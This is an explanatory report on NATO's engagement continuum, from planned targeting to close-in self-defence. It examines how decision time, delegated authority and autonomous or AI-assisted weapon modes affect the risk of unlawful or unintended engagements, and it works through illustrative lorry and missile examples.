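# The engagement continuum, from planned targeting to close-in defence, and how decision time affects risk when machines act

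## How armed forces decide to fire, and what machines do in the process

Armed forces use weapons under very different time pressures. Staff may plan a strike for weeks, while the crew of a ship under attack may have less than a minute to fire. NATO calls this range the engagement continuum. An engagement is an action, usually the use of weapons, that aims to deter, damage or neutralise a target.

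Two imagined cases show the two ends of the engagement continuum. In the first, a headquarters wants to destroy an ammunition depot. Analysts have watched the site for a month, a lawyer has read the file, and planners have chosen a bomb and a time of night when the road outside is empty. A general can still call off the strike while the aircraft is in the air. In the second, a warship's radar picks up an object low over the water, 25 kilometres away and closing at 300 metres per second. If it is a missile and nobody stops it, it will hit the ship in about 83 seconds. Suppose the crew needs 20 seconds to get a steady radar track, and the ship must launch its interceptor at least 25 seconds before impact. The officer in charge then has about 38 seconds to decide whether the object is a missile or a friendly jet with a broken radio.

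Those 38 seconds are the officer's decision time, which runs from when the officer has enough information to consider an engagement to the last moment at which the decision can still take effect. For the depot, it is weeks. Does a decision like the ship's carry more risk of hitting the wrong thing or breaking the law, and does it matter whether a machine gives the advice or does the firing? Intuitively, the answer to the first question is yes. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) drew on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. One of them, a targeting professional, was more guarded, saying that more time had not always brought more success, though nearly any US or NATO planner would want it.

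### The steps of an engagement

Both cases involve the same steps, but the ship's crew may complete some in a second and may have settled others months earlier, in training and standing orders.

| Step | The depot | The ship |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Satellite images show lorries coming and going | Radar picks up a fast, low object |
| Identify | Analysts link the lorries to an enemy unit and check the coordinates | The crew compares speed, height and course with those of known missiles, and sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer |
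| Judge lawfulness | A legal adviser reviews the file and the commander weighs the expected civilian harm | The officer applies the rules on self-defence |
| Choose a weapon | Planners compare bombs, fuzes and angles of attack | Range and speed leave one or two options |
| Authorise | A general approves the strike | The captain approves, or an officer to whom the captain has delegated the authority |
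| Fire | An aircrew releases the bomb | An operator, or the system itself, launches the interceptor |
| Assess | Analysts study new images for damage and civilian casualties | Radar shows within seconds whether the object is still coming |

Armed forces divide this sequence in different ways. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine for choosing and attacking targets, sets out a six-phase cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and ends with assessment. Ekelhof describes a shorter sequence within the phase in which units carry out the mission: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The early work of analysing how an enemy's fuel supply or air defence works as a whole can take many months, and she reports that planners prefer to begin in peacetime.

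The standard for identifying a target is positive identification, which means reasonable certainty, from observation and analysis, that an object or person is a valid military objective. NATO splits this into function and location, and the file on the depot could be wrong about either. The enemy may have moved the ammunition out and a bakery may have moved in, or the coordinates may belong to the building next door. Planners therefore have a separate step, vetting, in which they check whether the intelligence behind a target is still correct. Without this check, even a month of planning doesn't protect against outdated information. Ekelhof warns that skipping vetting can lead to inadvertent engagements and violations of the law.

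A target on a target list may still be unlawful to attack. NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement, and in war that assessment rests on international humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict. Three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and forbids directing attacks at the latter, though civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The principle of precautions in attack requires attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available, so fewer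 precautions may be feasible in half a minute than in a month.

To judge proportionality, a commander needs a collateral damage estimate, in which staff approximate the unintended casualties and damage an attack may cause, given the weapon's effects and what stands nearby. Ekelhof stresses that this estimate is uncertain. If the analysts do not know that a family sleeps in the depot's guardhouse, even a careful calculation will leave the family out. The estimate also informs the choice of weapon and how it is used, since a smaller bomb or a different angle may do the job with less danger to the houses across the road.

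Rules of engagement are orders from political and military leaders that set out when, where, against whom and with how much force their troops may act. They can be stricter than the law but never looser. For example, the law may allow an attack on a bridge while the rules forbid it because the alliance will need it next month. A commander has the authority to approve an engagement and may be able to delegate it down the chain of command, depending on the type of target, the risk and the expected collateral damage.

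Much of this process does not apply to the ship. NATO's targeting procedures do not cover close combat, and they do not limit self-defence, which the alliance understands as necessary and proportional force against an attack that is under way or imminent. Ekelhof notes that self-defence involves no elaborate targeting process, less planning time and fewer policy constraints, so she leaves automated self-defence systems out of her analysis. This is sensible for a study of targeting, but it means that the most detailed accounts of how armed forces guard against error describe planned engagements, where there is more time to decide.

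### Unlawful and unintended engagements

People who argue about risk in this field often confuse two kinds of failure, unintended engagements and unlawful ones. An unintended engagement is force used against someone or something the responsible people did not mean to hit. An unlawful engagement is one that breaks the law, regardless of intent.

Whether an attack is lawful is a separate question from whether its result was intended. If a commander orders artillery fire on a market that he knows to be full of civilians and empty of soldiers, and the shells land where he wanted them, the attack is unlawful and its result is intended. The ship's officer, by contrast, might make every check that 38 seconds allow, get no answer to the radio query, fire, and destroy a jet of her own air force. She did not intend this, and she has probably broken no rule of the law of armed conflict, under which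 people are judged by what they could reasonably know at the time. Many real cases are both unlawful and unintended, such as a strike on a hospital by a crew that never checked its coordinates.

Some civilian harm is neither unlawful nor mistaken. A commander may foresee that a strike on the depot will kill two civilians, judge this proportionate, and be legally correct. An accurate count of civilian casualties will still include those two deaths, so the count alone does not give the number of unlawful or mistaken engagements.

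When the Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the policy's purpose was to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The policy lists many causes of such failures, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, coding errors, lost communications, cyber attacks, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. Shortage of time is not on the list. The list is explicitly incomplete, so this omission is only weak evidence, but it fits a plausible view of how short decision times add to risk. A decoy can fool a radar however much time is available, but when time is short, people lose the chance to notice the mistake.

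### Machines that advise and machines that fire

Machines have two roles in this sequence. An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a human who decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence, and that some people count landmines among them. Ekelhof lists defensive systems, including the Phalanx gun on ships and the Patriot missile battery on land, that have existed for decades and can search for, detect, track and engage targets and check for a kill by themselves.

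An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one will attack it unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person must believe it and act on it before it causes harm. That person is a safeguard only to the extent that they check the system's output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, weakens this safeguard. Blanchard and Bruun fear that bias and speed together can turn an advisory system into a "de facto" autonomous weapon whose operator passively approves its recommendations.

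The same machine can switch between these roles. In manual mode, a Patriot battery detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the selected target on its own. It is therefore often more useful to classify a machine by what it does in a given engagement than by its type. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one "military AI" system will not always apply to another, since the label covers everything from software for reading satellite images to weapons that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target.

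Machines can also give analysts more time to think. Software can sort a month of drone footage in an hour, so analysts can consider what it found instead of reviewing the footage themselves. Their commanders decide how to use the time saved, however, and may prefer to use it on more targets. Blanchard and Bruun worry that faster decisions can mean more attacks in quick succession, some of them before better information about the target arrives.

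Humans can take three roles. The officer on the ship might approve each engagement, so that the system fires only when she gives the order. She might instead supervise a system that will fire unless she stops it; the time she has to stop it is the veto window. Or she and her superiors might set limits beforehand on target types, area and duration, and let the system act within them. People in the field often call these arrangements "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

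The veto window depends on the system's design as well as the threat. If the engineers let the ship's system fire as soon as it has a steady track, the officer may have only a second or two to veto. If they make it wait until the last useful moment, she has the full 38 seconds, but a miss then leaves no time for a second shot.

Limits set beforehand raise a different problem with time. Blanchard and Bruun explain that the users of an autonomous weapon must make their legal assessment before they activate it, and that assessment can become outdated in a changing environment. A weapon that circles over a road for six hours may pick its target in a fraction of a second, relying on a human judgement about civilian traffic made hours earlier. The problem is the long gap between judgement and shot, and has little to do with haste. The current US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09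 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, offers a partial answer by requiring a system that cannot keep within its limits to end the engagement or seek further input from an operator.

Officials do not always describe these roles consistently. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the news site NOTUS, quotes a defence official as saying that under this directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Yet before the directive was revised in 2023, the Washington research institute CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the policy neither required a human in the loop nor used the phrase. The Department of Defense requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for all three roles.

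The definitions are under review. The 2023 revision of the directive kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. That definition expressly includes systems that an operator can override. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for a more modest update of the existing terms.

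### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether short decision times are more dangerous, but none is enough alone. Theory can explain why haste should produce errors, but not how many. In experiments, researchers can change the time limit and keep everything else the same, but the participants know nobody will die. Accident investigators reconstruct real decisions almost second by second, but only the ones that ended badly, and nobody writes reports on the many times the same crew, with the same equipment, correctly held its fire.

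Records of civilian harm cover far more engagements, but they seldom show how long anyone had to decide, and they mix lawful, unlawful and mistaken attacks. Evidence on AI systems in current wars is even more limited because armed forces keep the details secret. Wood and colleagues say they had to extrapolate from public information for some systems. Legal analysis establishes what people owe to those they might harm, but not how often they fail to meet those obligations.

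The effect of decision time is also hard to isolate in evidence from real wars, because short-notice engagements differ from planned ones in other ways. The troops may be under fire, the enemy may be close, and nobody may have had a chance to see who else is in the building. Planned strikes can suffer from old data, a low threshold for calling someone a target, or so many targets that each gets little attention. A fair test would hold the data, the threshold and the number of attacks constant and vary only the decision time. Of all these sources, only experiments come close to that.

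## The engagement continuum in military doctrine: procedure, authority and time

The idea of an engagement continuum comes from section 1.4 of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), or AJP-3.9. This is Edition B, which succeeded NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016). Edition B is probably still in force. The British government continues to offer it on its page *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)* (2017), and in mid-2026 a commercial catalogue of standards listed the November 2021 text as "active, Most Current".

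In the short text of Section 1.4, NATO explains only deliberate and dynamic targeting. For combat engagement and self-defence, readers must rely on a definition, a few sentences on scope and a paragraph on law.

An imaginary enemy lorry with a rocket launcher on its bed and a machine gun on its cab can illustrate all four types. At night it is parked in a walled yard behind a factory, 150 metres from a row of houses.

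### Deliberate targeting and the six-phase cycle

In deliberate targeting, a force engages targets that it knows exist and that staff have validated by checking them against the commander's aims, the rules of engagement and the law. NATO distinguishes scheduled targets, which a unit attacks at a set time, from on-call targets, for which planners prepare an attack without setting a time. The process starts from the plan, so if a commander decides that the enemy's rockets threaten the campaign, for example, analysts then look for launchers.

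Such targets go through NATO's joint targeting cycle, which has six phases. For the lorry they would run roughly as follows.

1. The commander of the joint task force, the headquarters that runs the operation, turns political direction into objectives. The member states, sitting as the North Atlantic Council, have already approved broad sets of targets, and one of these, missiles, covers the launcher.
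2. Analysts work out what the lorry is, where it parks, what it does and why it matters to the enemy. Intelligence staff check their work. A validation board, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, then decides whether the lorry belongs on the joint target list. The board can attach restrictions, such as no attack during the factory's day shift. Protected places, such as a clinic down the road, go on a no-strike list.
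3. Specialists match a weapon to the target, measure its exact coordinates and estimate the collateral damage.
4. The task force commander ranks the targets and gives final approval. The list that results is a formal order to the air, land and naval commands to engage.
5. The air command plans the mission and flies it, while staff watch for changes that call for a different plan.
6. Analysts assess the damage, including civilian casualties, and recommend whether to attack again.

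The main benefit of the extra time is that more people examine the case. The intelligence staff who check a target's file coordinate that work at least one level of command above the task force, which gives the check some independence. Staff must also keep formal records of decisions and advice, especially in the second and fourth phases. However, NATO removed its references to vetting, the check for outdated intelligence, from this edition because it considers vetting a national responsibility. NATO's own quality control partly overlaps with vetting, but how thoroughly anyone rechecks the yard may now depend on which country supplied the file.

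NATO does not specify how long the whole cycle should take. It warns that targeting needs considerable lead time, but accepts that analysts can do the basic work on an obvious military objective very quickly. A complex target, or one near civilian buildings, takes longer. Analysts could prepare the file on the lorry quickly if it were parked in open desert, but would need more time if it were in its yard beside the houses.

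Who can approve a strike depends largely on how much civilian harm the staff expect. The North Atlantic Council sets the permitted level of collateral damage for the whole operation. NATO's senior commander in Europe, known as SACEUR, passes this limit on to the task force commander, who may delegate authority for lower levels to the air, land and naval commands. If the estimate for the yard exceeds the task force commander's limit, he has to refer the decision up the chain of command. The country that provides the aircraft can also refuse to take part, so the strike may need approval from both NATO and a national authority.

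### The 72-hour air tasking timeline

A strike by aircraft also has to fit the air headquarters' planning cycle. NATO's air doctrine, AJP-3.3 (current edition February 2026), describes an air tasking cycle that usually has six phases of its own. Staff settle the air strategy, select actions and targets, match weapons and aircraft to them, write the air tasking order, carry it out and assess the results. The order sets out what each unit will fly and normally covers 24 hours. The doctrine mentions the cycle's length only in passing, noting that assessment is not limited to "the 72-hour cycle", and its written description of the phases does not divide those hours among them.

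Suppose the 72 hours include the day of flying, and a crew is to bomb the yard early on Wednesday. Staff would start on Monday, choose weapons and aircraft by Tuesday afternoon and release the order that evening. On Wednesday they would be running that day's order, finishing Thursday's and starting Friday's. NATO states only that staff usually have several orders at different stages at once.

The decision time for any one target differs from the seventy-two-hour cycle. Analysts may have known about the lorry for months before Monday, and the crew can still abort on Wednesday. The length of the cycle also doesn't show how much attention the lorry receives. A board that considers sixty targets in a two-hour daily meeting spends an average of two minutes on each, about three times what the ship's officer had in the earlier example. Staff will have spent far longer on each file beforehand, but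 the decision can still be hurried at the one meeting where somebody might have stopped the strike.

The tasking order helps explain where purely scheduled attacks stop. Once the air headquarters has released Wednesday's order, planners cannot add a newly found target to it through the normal process. They can wait for a later order or redirect something already flying.

On-call targets combine deliberate and dynamic targeting. Suppose the lorry leaves its yard on most days, but nobody can predict when. Planners can validate it as a target, choose weapons, set the conditions for an attack and keep an aircraft waiting. When a drone crew sees the lorry drive out, the waiting aircraft attacks. NATO treats this as deliberate targeting because of the planning, but expects units to carry it out by dynamic targeting. Analysts settled the lorry's function weeks ago, but somebody still has to establish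 where it is and who is standing next to it in the last few minutes before the attack. The label "deliberate" is therefore not a reliable way to sort strikes into slow and fast.

### Dynamic targeting and the shorter cycle

Dynamic targeting is for targets that a force detects, locates or selects too late for the deliberate process. NATO places it in current operations, usually the current 24-hour period. The target may be one that staff had validated but not chosen for the day, one with a half-finished file, or one that nobody expected but that meets the commander's criteria. The remaining work depends on how much staff have already done. If a lorry is already on the joint target list, they mainly need to confirm that this is the same lorry and examine its new surroundings. If nobody has seen it before, they have to develop, validate and prioritise it immediately.

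They do this with a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Apart from "exploit", it matches the one Ekelhof describes.

Suppose a drone crew finds the lorry on a country road at 14:10. In the "fix" step, staff point more sensors at it, measure its coordinates, make a first assessment of the risks and work out how long they have to attack. They then track it to maintain positive identification and learn how civilians move around it. Most of the remaining checks fall in the "target" step. Staff confirm that the attack satisfies the rules of engagement and the limits on collateral damage, make sure no friendly aircraft is in the way, finish the risk assessment, choose the weapon and obtain final approval. During "engage", they keep watching the scene. In "exploit", they use any opening the strike creates, and in "assess", they find out what it did.

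This sequence compresses the work on coordinates, weapons and collateral damage that specialists would spread over days in the six-phase cycle. It also relies on earlier decisions. The North Atlantic Council has approved the target sets, lawyers have advised on the rules of engagement, and the clinic is already on the no-strike list. Commanders can delegate the approval itself. In NATO, the air commander can let mission commanders on the ground, at sea or in the air redirect sorties to higher-priority targets, as long as they notify the air headquarters.

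An unexpected target still gets a legal assessment, but not the slower review by people outside the cell that wants to attack it. This is partly because there is less time and partly because of how the headquarters is organised, since it could keep an independent analyst on duty for such cases.

Organisation also changes the decision time. In an invented example, staff identify a lorry at 14:15 and expect it to disappear under cover at 14:40. The nearest aircraft is 12 minutes away and its bomb takes a minute to fall. If the commander wants to approve the strike before she diverts the aircraft, she must decide by 14:27, which gives her 12 minutes. If she sends the aircraft at once and decides while it is on its way, she has until 14:39, or 24 minutes. Sending the aircraft first doubles her decision time without any change in the lorry's behaviour, but it takes the aircraft off another job.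 The same reasoning applies to any strike in which the weapon has to travel.

NATO describes two other short cycles, in which the decision comes at different points. In "decide, detect, deliver, assess", commanders make most of the decisions before a target is detected. They say which targets matter and set standards for a sighting, such as how precise and how recent it must be. When a sensor finds a lorry, the guns can fire quickly if the sighting meets those standards and the legal and other requirements are satisfied. Special operations forces more often use "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse, disseminate", which NATO considers useful when a unit seeks approval only after it has detected its target. The approving officer then has less time but knows more about the scene.

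### Time-sensitive targets and the acceptance of risk

Some targets must be engaged faster than the normal timeline allows. NATO calls these time-sensitive targets. They include targets that endanger friendly forces, or soon will, and fleeting targets of high value to the campaign. The label gives a target priority without creating a fifth type of engagement. Time-sensitive targets can be handled through deliberate targeting, usually as on-call targets, or through dynamic targeting.

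Most of the speed comes from preparation. The task force commander draws up a matrix in advance that lists, for each kind of time-sensitive target, its priority, who may approve an attack, which rules of engagement apply, how much collateral damage the approving officer may accept and the requirements for identifying it. When a launcher appears, staff look up the row for that kind of target.

NATO's sample matrix includes a vehicle much like the lorry. A loaded missile launcher within range of NATO's forces or key infrastructure is to be attacked immediately with any available asset, ahead of all planned targets, but the authority to order the attack stays with the commander of the joint task force. For a dangerous air-defence missile, a component commander such as the head of the air command may decide, while one of the rows on enemy leaders reserves the decision for SACEUR. NATO generally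 advises delegating to the lowest practical level, but the sample shows that urgent decisions are not always delegated, because their political weight can keep authority at a higher level.

NATO also says that commanders may have to accept more risk to engage these targets. An annex lists three kinds: risk to NATO's own forces, including from friendly fire; risk to the success of the operation; and the risk of collateral damage. Commanders may judge a target so threatening that they accept more of this risk and attack it as soon as it is detected, provided the attack complies with the law of armed conflict. They still set minimum requirements for positive identification beforehand, which may require several sensors or sources, particularly in a city.

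This is the doctrine's plainest acknowledgement that acting faster increases risk. It is weaker evidence about decision time than it looks, because it sets out the risks commanders may accept but does not record how their attacks turned out. It also mixes the urgency of a target with its value. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a port gives the attacker a greater military advantage than destroying an empty lorry, so proportionality may allow more expected civilian harm even if the staff have all afternoon to decide. A force that recorded more civilian deaths from attacks on time-sensitive targets would have to separate the effects of urgency and value before it blamed haste.

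### Combat engagement

Combat engagement is fighting that moves too fast for targeting but is not self-defence. NATO added a definition in the 2021 edition, describing it as action to accomplish a mission, within the law of armed conflict and approved rules of engagement, when the need to act immediately makes deliberate and dynamic targeting infeasible. NATO warns in its air doctrine that "targeting is not to be confused with combat engagement".

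Suppose a platoon of armoured vehicles is advancing towards a bridge, comes round a bend and sees the lorry 900 metres ahead. The lorry's crew has not noticed the platoon, so nobody is under attack. The platoon leader recognises the lorry as an enemy launcher, looks for civilians near or behind it, and orders her gunner to fire. No analyst has measured its coordinates or calculated a collateral damage estimate. She has to judge its position and the likely collateral damage herself, relying on her training and the rules of engagement she received before setting out.

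NATO's definition of combat engagement does not specify who may authorise one or set a time for it. In practice the commander on the spot usually has the authority, within the rules of engagement. NATO defines the category by what is not feasible, so its boundary depends on the force's abilities. A headquarters that can run the whole find-to-engage sequence in four minutes can handle an encounter as dynamic targeting, where a slower headquarters would have to leave it to the platoon leader. Faster software could therefore add checks to some engagements by giving staff time to take part.

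### Self-defence and Belgium's objection

A second later the lorry's crew sees the platoon and opens fire with the machine gun. The engagement is now self-defence, which NATO treats as an individual right, so any soldier in the platoon may shoot back without asking permission. The force used must be proportional to what is needed to stop the threat, which is a separate requirement from the proportionality test for civilian harm.

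The distance, the lorry and the gunner are the same as before, but the lorry's crew are behaving differently, and this moves the authority to fire from the platoon leader to everyone present. Soldiers exercise this right under their own country's law and policy, so the details vary by nationality. NATO gives no minimum or maximum time. The test depends on the threat, though troops can stretch the label to cover attacks that were neither urgent nor defensive.

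A NATO document illustrates the continuum in armed conflict with a figure, and Belgium recorded a reservation about how the figure shows self-defence. According to the reservation, a blue rectangle represents the law of armed conflict and a red one represents self-defence. Belgium wants the blue rectangle to extend further beyond the red one because the law of armed conflict still applies in self-defence. It cites a page in NATO's doctrine for land targeting as a model.

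NATO's own passage on the no-strike list supports the Belgian view. NATO allows troops to engage a listed place in self-defence only if they respect the relevant provisions of the law of armed conflict. If the lorry's crew fires from the forecourt of the clinic, the platoon may defend itself, but the patients inside do not lose their protection. The figure alone might suggest otherwise. Lawyers disagree about how this body of law fits with the separate rules on self-defence.

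### Close air support for troops under attack

The platoon is now pinned down and calls for an aircraft. Close air support consists of air attacks on enemy forces near friendly troops, and it requires detailed coordination with those troops. This method can be used at different points on the continuum. The same aircraft could support a planned assault one day and a patrol in trouble the next.

Air support can come quickly because the air headquarters plans for it in advance, and the tasking order can settle which aircraft will be available many hours before anyone knows what they will attack. NATO places an air support operations centre beside a senior land headquarters to handle immediate requests. The centre assigns attack aircraft to controllers with the troops and can launch others from alert on the ground. If it has the authority, it also changes the tasks of aircraft already flying.

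A controller on the ground then describes the target, gives its location and marks where the friendly troops are. The pilot reads back the critical details, they confirm that they mean the same lorry, and the controller clears the pilot to release. NATO lets the supported ground commander delegate authority for a specific engagement to the controller, who may also be in another aircraft, but the commander remains responsible for the weapon's use. Two people with different views of the scene can catch each other's errors, unless they both mistake the same lorry for the target.

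Distance from friendly troops matters as much as time. If the lorry is 200 metres from the platoon, a bomb that lands short can kill the people it was meant to save. A commander with ten minutes to decide may therefore face a riskier choice than one with ten seconds and an empty field in front of him. This makes it hard to tell from the results of close air support how haste affects risk.

### How point-defence weapons divide the decision

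If the lorry, which was built to launch rockets, fires one at the platoon's base, the operator of the radar-guided gun protecting the base has 21 seconds to decide whether to shoot the rocket down.

Weapons of this kind usually offer several operating modes. Manufacturers name and divide them differently, but four cover the main possibilities. In manual mode, the operator picks the track from the display, assigns the gun and fires it. In consent mode, the system selects the track and prepares the shot, then waits for the operator to approve it. In veto mode, the system announces the shot and fires after a set delay unless the operator stops it. In automatic mode, the system fires as soon as an object meets its criteria, and the operator can intervene only by switching the mode off or halting fire in progress.

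The choice between consent and veto matters most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is confused or busy with another alarm. The gun then stays silent in consent mode and the rocket gets through, whereas in veto mode it fires even if the object is a friendly helicopter on an odd course. Both modes can give her the same 21 seconds, so decision time alone does not determine which mistake the system will tend to make.

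If the lorry launches a barrage of twenty rockets, the operator has about one second for each, and consent mode is no longer realistic. Her commander may have put the gun in automatic mode hours before, when he expected an attack. He would have made that decision calmly and with time to spare, but about a class of objects, without seeing any of them.

Air-defence crews also receive orders that set when they may fire, including at unidentified targets. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a formal order. A switch from tight to free lowers the threshold for firing without changing the decision time. Investigators of a mistaken shot therefore need to know which order was in force as well as how long the crew had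 to decide.

Slow planning helps these fast decisions in two ways. NATO prefers layered air and missile defence, which gives defenders several chances to engage, so the gun at the base should be the last resort. It also wants the air tasking order to include flights that only pass through the area, to reduce the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft. An operator with 21 seconds has no time to contact every squadron but can check whether a track matches a flight on the order, provided that someone entered the flight two days earlier and the system displays it correctly.

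### American and Australian terms

Like NATO, American and Australian forces distinguish between deliberate and dynamic targeting, but the United States reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations. It defines a target more narrowly, as an entity or object that performs a function for the threat, while NATO's definition also covers areas and people's attitudes and thought processes. American documents usually say "law of war" where NATO says "law of armed conflict". The U.S. armed services also publish their own manuals, such as the Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025).

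The 2021 NATO document tells staff to presume, when in doubt, that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. In one of its reservations, the United States refused to accept this as a legal presumption and argued that it might demand a degree of certainty unrealistic in combat. The Pentagon moved closer to NATO's position when it revised its law of war manual in 2023. Short decision times tend to leave people with more doubt, so this rule matters most at the fast end of the continuum.

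### The types compared

Only a few of the times associated with the continuum come from doctrine. NATO doctrine gives the 24-hour period for dynamic targeting, the 24-hour tasking order and the 72-hour air cycle. Practitioners commonly give rough estimates of minutes to hours for a dynamic strike, and seconds to minutes for combat engagement and self-defence, though these vary with the weapon and the unit. The table shows which times come from doctrine and which are estimates.

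| Type | Time | Checks | Who may authorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, scheduled: the lorry in its yard | Doctrine: a 72-hour air cycle, with no length for the full targeting cycle. Practitioners' estimate, from Ekelhof: many months for analysis of a whole enemy system | Full target development, quality control, legal review, validation board, collateral damage estimate | Task force commander or a delegate; SACEUR or the North Atlantic Council for sensitive cases; the nation providing the aircraft can refuse |
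| Deliberate, on-call: the lorry on its next trip out | Doctrine: planned ahead, with no set time of attack. Practitioners' estimate: minutes to hours once found | As above for the lorry itself; location and surroundings at the last moment | As above, often with conditions settled in advance |
| Dynamic: the lorry on a country road | Doctrine: usually the current 24-hour period. Practitioners' estimate: minutes to hours | Identification, collateral damage, rules of engagement and airspace, all within the short cycle; more work if the target is new | The holder of delegated engagement authority |
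| Combat engagement: the lorry round the bend | Doctrine: no figure. Practitioners' estimate: seconds to minutes | Recognition, a look at the surroundings, law and rules of engagement as trained and briefed | Usually the commander on the spot |
| Self-defence: the lorry opens fire | Doctrine: no figure. Practitioners' estimate: seconds to minutes | An attack under way or imminent; necessary and proportional force; the law of armed conflict in war | Any individual, under national law and policy; for a defensive weapon, often whoever selected its mode |

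## Why less time should mean more mistakes: the argument in theory

At the fast end of the engagement continuum, fewer people check each decision, and they have less time to do it. It seems obvious that more of these decisions will go wrong, and writers on military AI often take this for granted. For example, Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, warns that the time between a warning and a response shrinks while the uncertainty remains. The argument for this has five premises.

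1. Faster threats, and threats that defenders see later, leave less time to decide.
2. With less time, people and machines gather less evidence and review it less well, so they misjudge more targets.
3. When missing a real attack would be a disaster, defenders fire on weaker evidence.
4. Most things that resemble an attack are harmless, so even a good detector raises many false alarms.
5. When a machine does the firing, one fault can cause several wrong engagements before anybody stops it.

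The conclusion is that engagements with less decision time go wrong more often, and that machines make this worse. But low firing thresholds and false alarms would cause wrong engagements even if the crew had plenty of time.

Numbers below without a named source are illustrative. They show how the quantities interact and do not describe any real weapon.

### How much time a threat leaves

For a ship or base under attack, decision time follows from a simple budget:

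decision time = (detection range − minimum intercept range) / threat speed − system time

The minimum intercept range is the closest distance at which the defender can still stop the threat safely. System time is the time needed to form a radar track, aim, launch, and fly the interceptor out to the minimum range. It excludes the time spent deciding.

Suppose the radar detects a missile at 20 km, the minimum intercept range is 2 km and system time is 15 seconds. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 60 seconds to cross the 18 km in between, which leaves 45 seconds to decide. At 900 metres per second it takes 20 seconds, which leaves 5 seconds. Tripling the speed cuts decision time to a ninth, because system time stays the same.

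Engineers have worked within time limits this short for decades. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) described work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory on defending American warships. The Earth's curvature may hide a sea-skimming missile until it is about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) away. At half a nautical mile per second, the missile would hit the ship 20 seconds later. The paper put a typical manual decision at 15 seconds, which leaves 5 seconds for everything else, and concluded that nobody could approve each shot by hand.

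Attackers can deliberately shorten the time a defender has to respond. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* lists flying fast, flying low and reflecting less radar energy as the three main ways to do it. In its example, a radar detects a missile at 56 km and the defender takes 10 seconds to launch an interceptor that flies at the speed of sound. If the missile flies at the same speed, the two meet about 26 km from the defender. If it flies three times as fast, they meet about 11 km away, which leaves much less room for a second attempt.

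The defender can recover some of this time. In the example with 5 seconds left, cutting system time from 15 seconds to 5 would triple decision time to 15 seconds. To gain the same 10 seconds through earlier detection, the radar would have to detect the missile at 29 km. That would take about 4.4 times the power, by Boord and Hoffman's rule that doubling a radar's range takes 16 times the power, and the extra power would not help against a missile still below the horizon. Speeding up the system may therefore be the easiest way to give a person longer to think.

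The time budget for close-in defence can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but that calculation does not apply to the whole continuum. A parked lorry, for example, is not approaching anyone. If a commander has ten minutes to approve a strike on it, that is because she wants to hit it before it leaves, and she can usually let it go.

### What an extra second of evidence is worth

Suppose an officer is watching a radar track that is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet. Each second the sensors give her one reading. The readings average d/2 for a missile and −d/2 for a jet, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. She adds up the readings and decides "missile" if the total is positive.

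After t seconds the average total is dt/2 away from zero. The noise in the total has grown only to √t, because random errors partly cancel out. Dividing the first by the second gives her chance of being wrong:

error = Φ(−d√t/2)

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets, and d measures how different the two kinds of object look in one second of readings. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) derives the same result in different notation for a person who must answer at a fixed moment.

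With d = 1, the officer is wrong about 31% of the time after 1 second, 16% after 4 seconds, 2.3% after 16 seconds and 0.003% after 64 seconds. Each extra second helps less than the one before, so a planner who takes three weeks instead of two would gain almost nothing by this calculation. Extra time should therefore reduce errors much more when decisions take seconds than when they take days. When a strike goes wrong after weeks of planning, the cause is probably something other than a lack of time, such as an outdated file.

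Better sensors can make up for having less time. Doubling d has the same effect as quadrupling t, so an officer whose sensors separate jets from missiles twice as clearly needs only 4 seconds to cut her error to 2.3%.

Faster processing may do the same. A machine that gathers evidence 16 times faster than the officer reaches 2.3% in one second. The argument would therefore seem not to apply to a machine that is fast enough, provided that two conditions hold.

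A faster computer cannot use evidence that does not exist yet. If a radar scans an object once every four seconds, faster processing will not make it scan more often. Some evidence also depends on what other people do. A pilot needs a few seconds to answer a radio call or turn away, and a family needs longer to walk out of a house.

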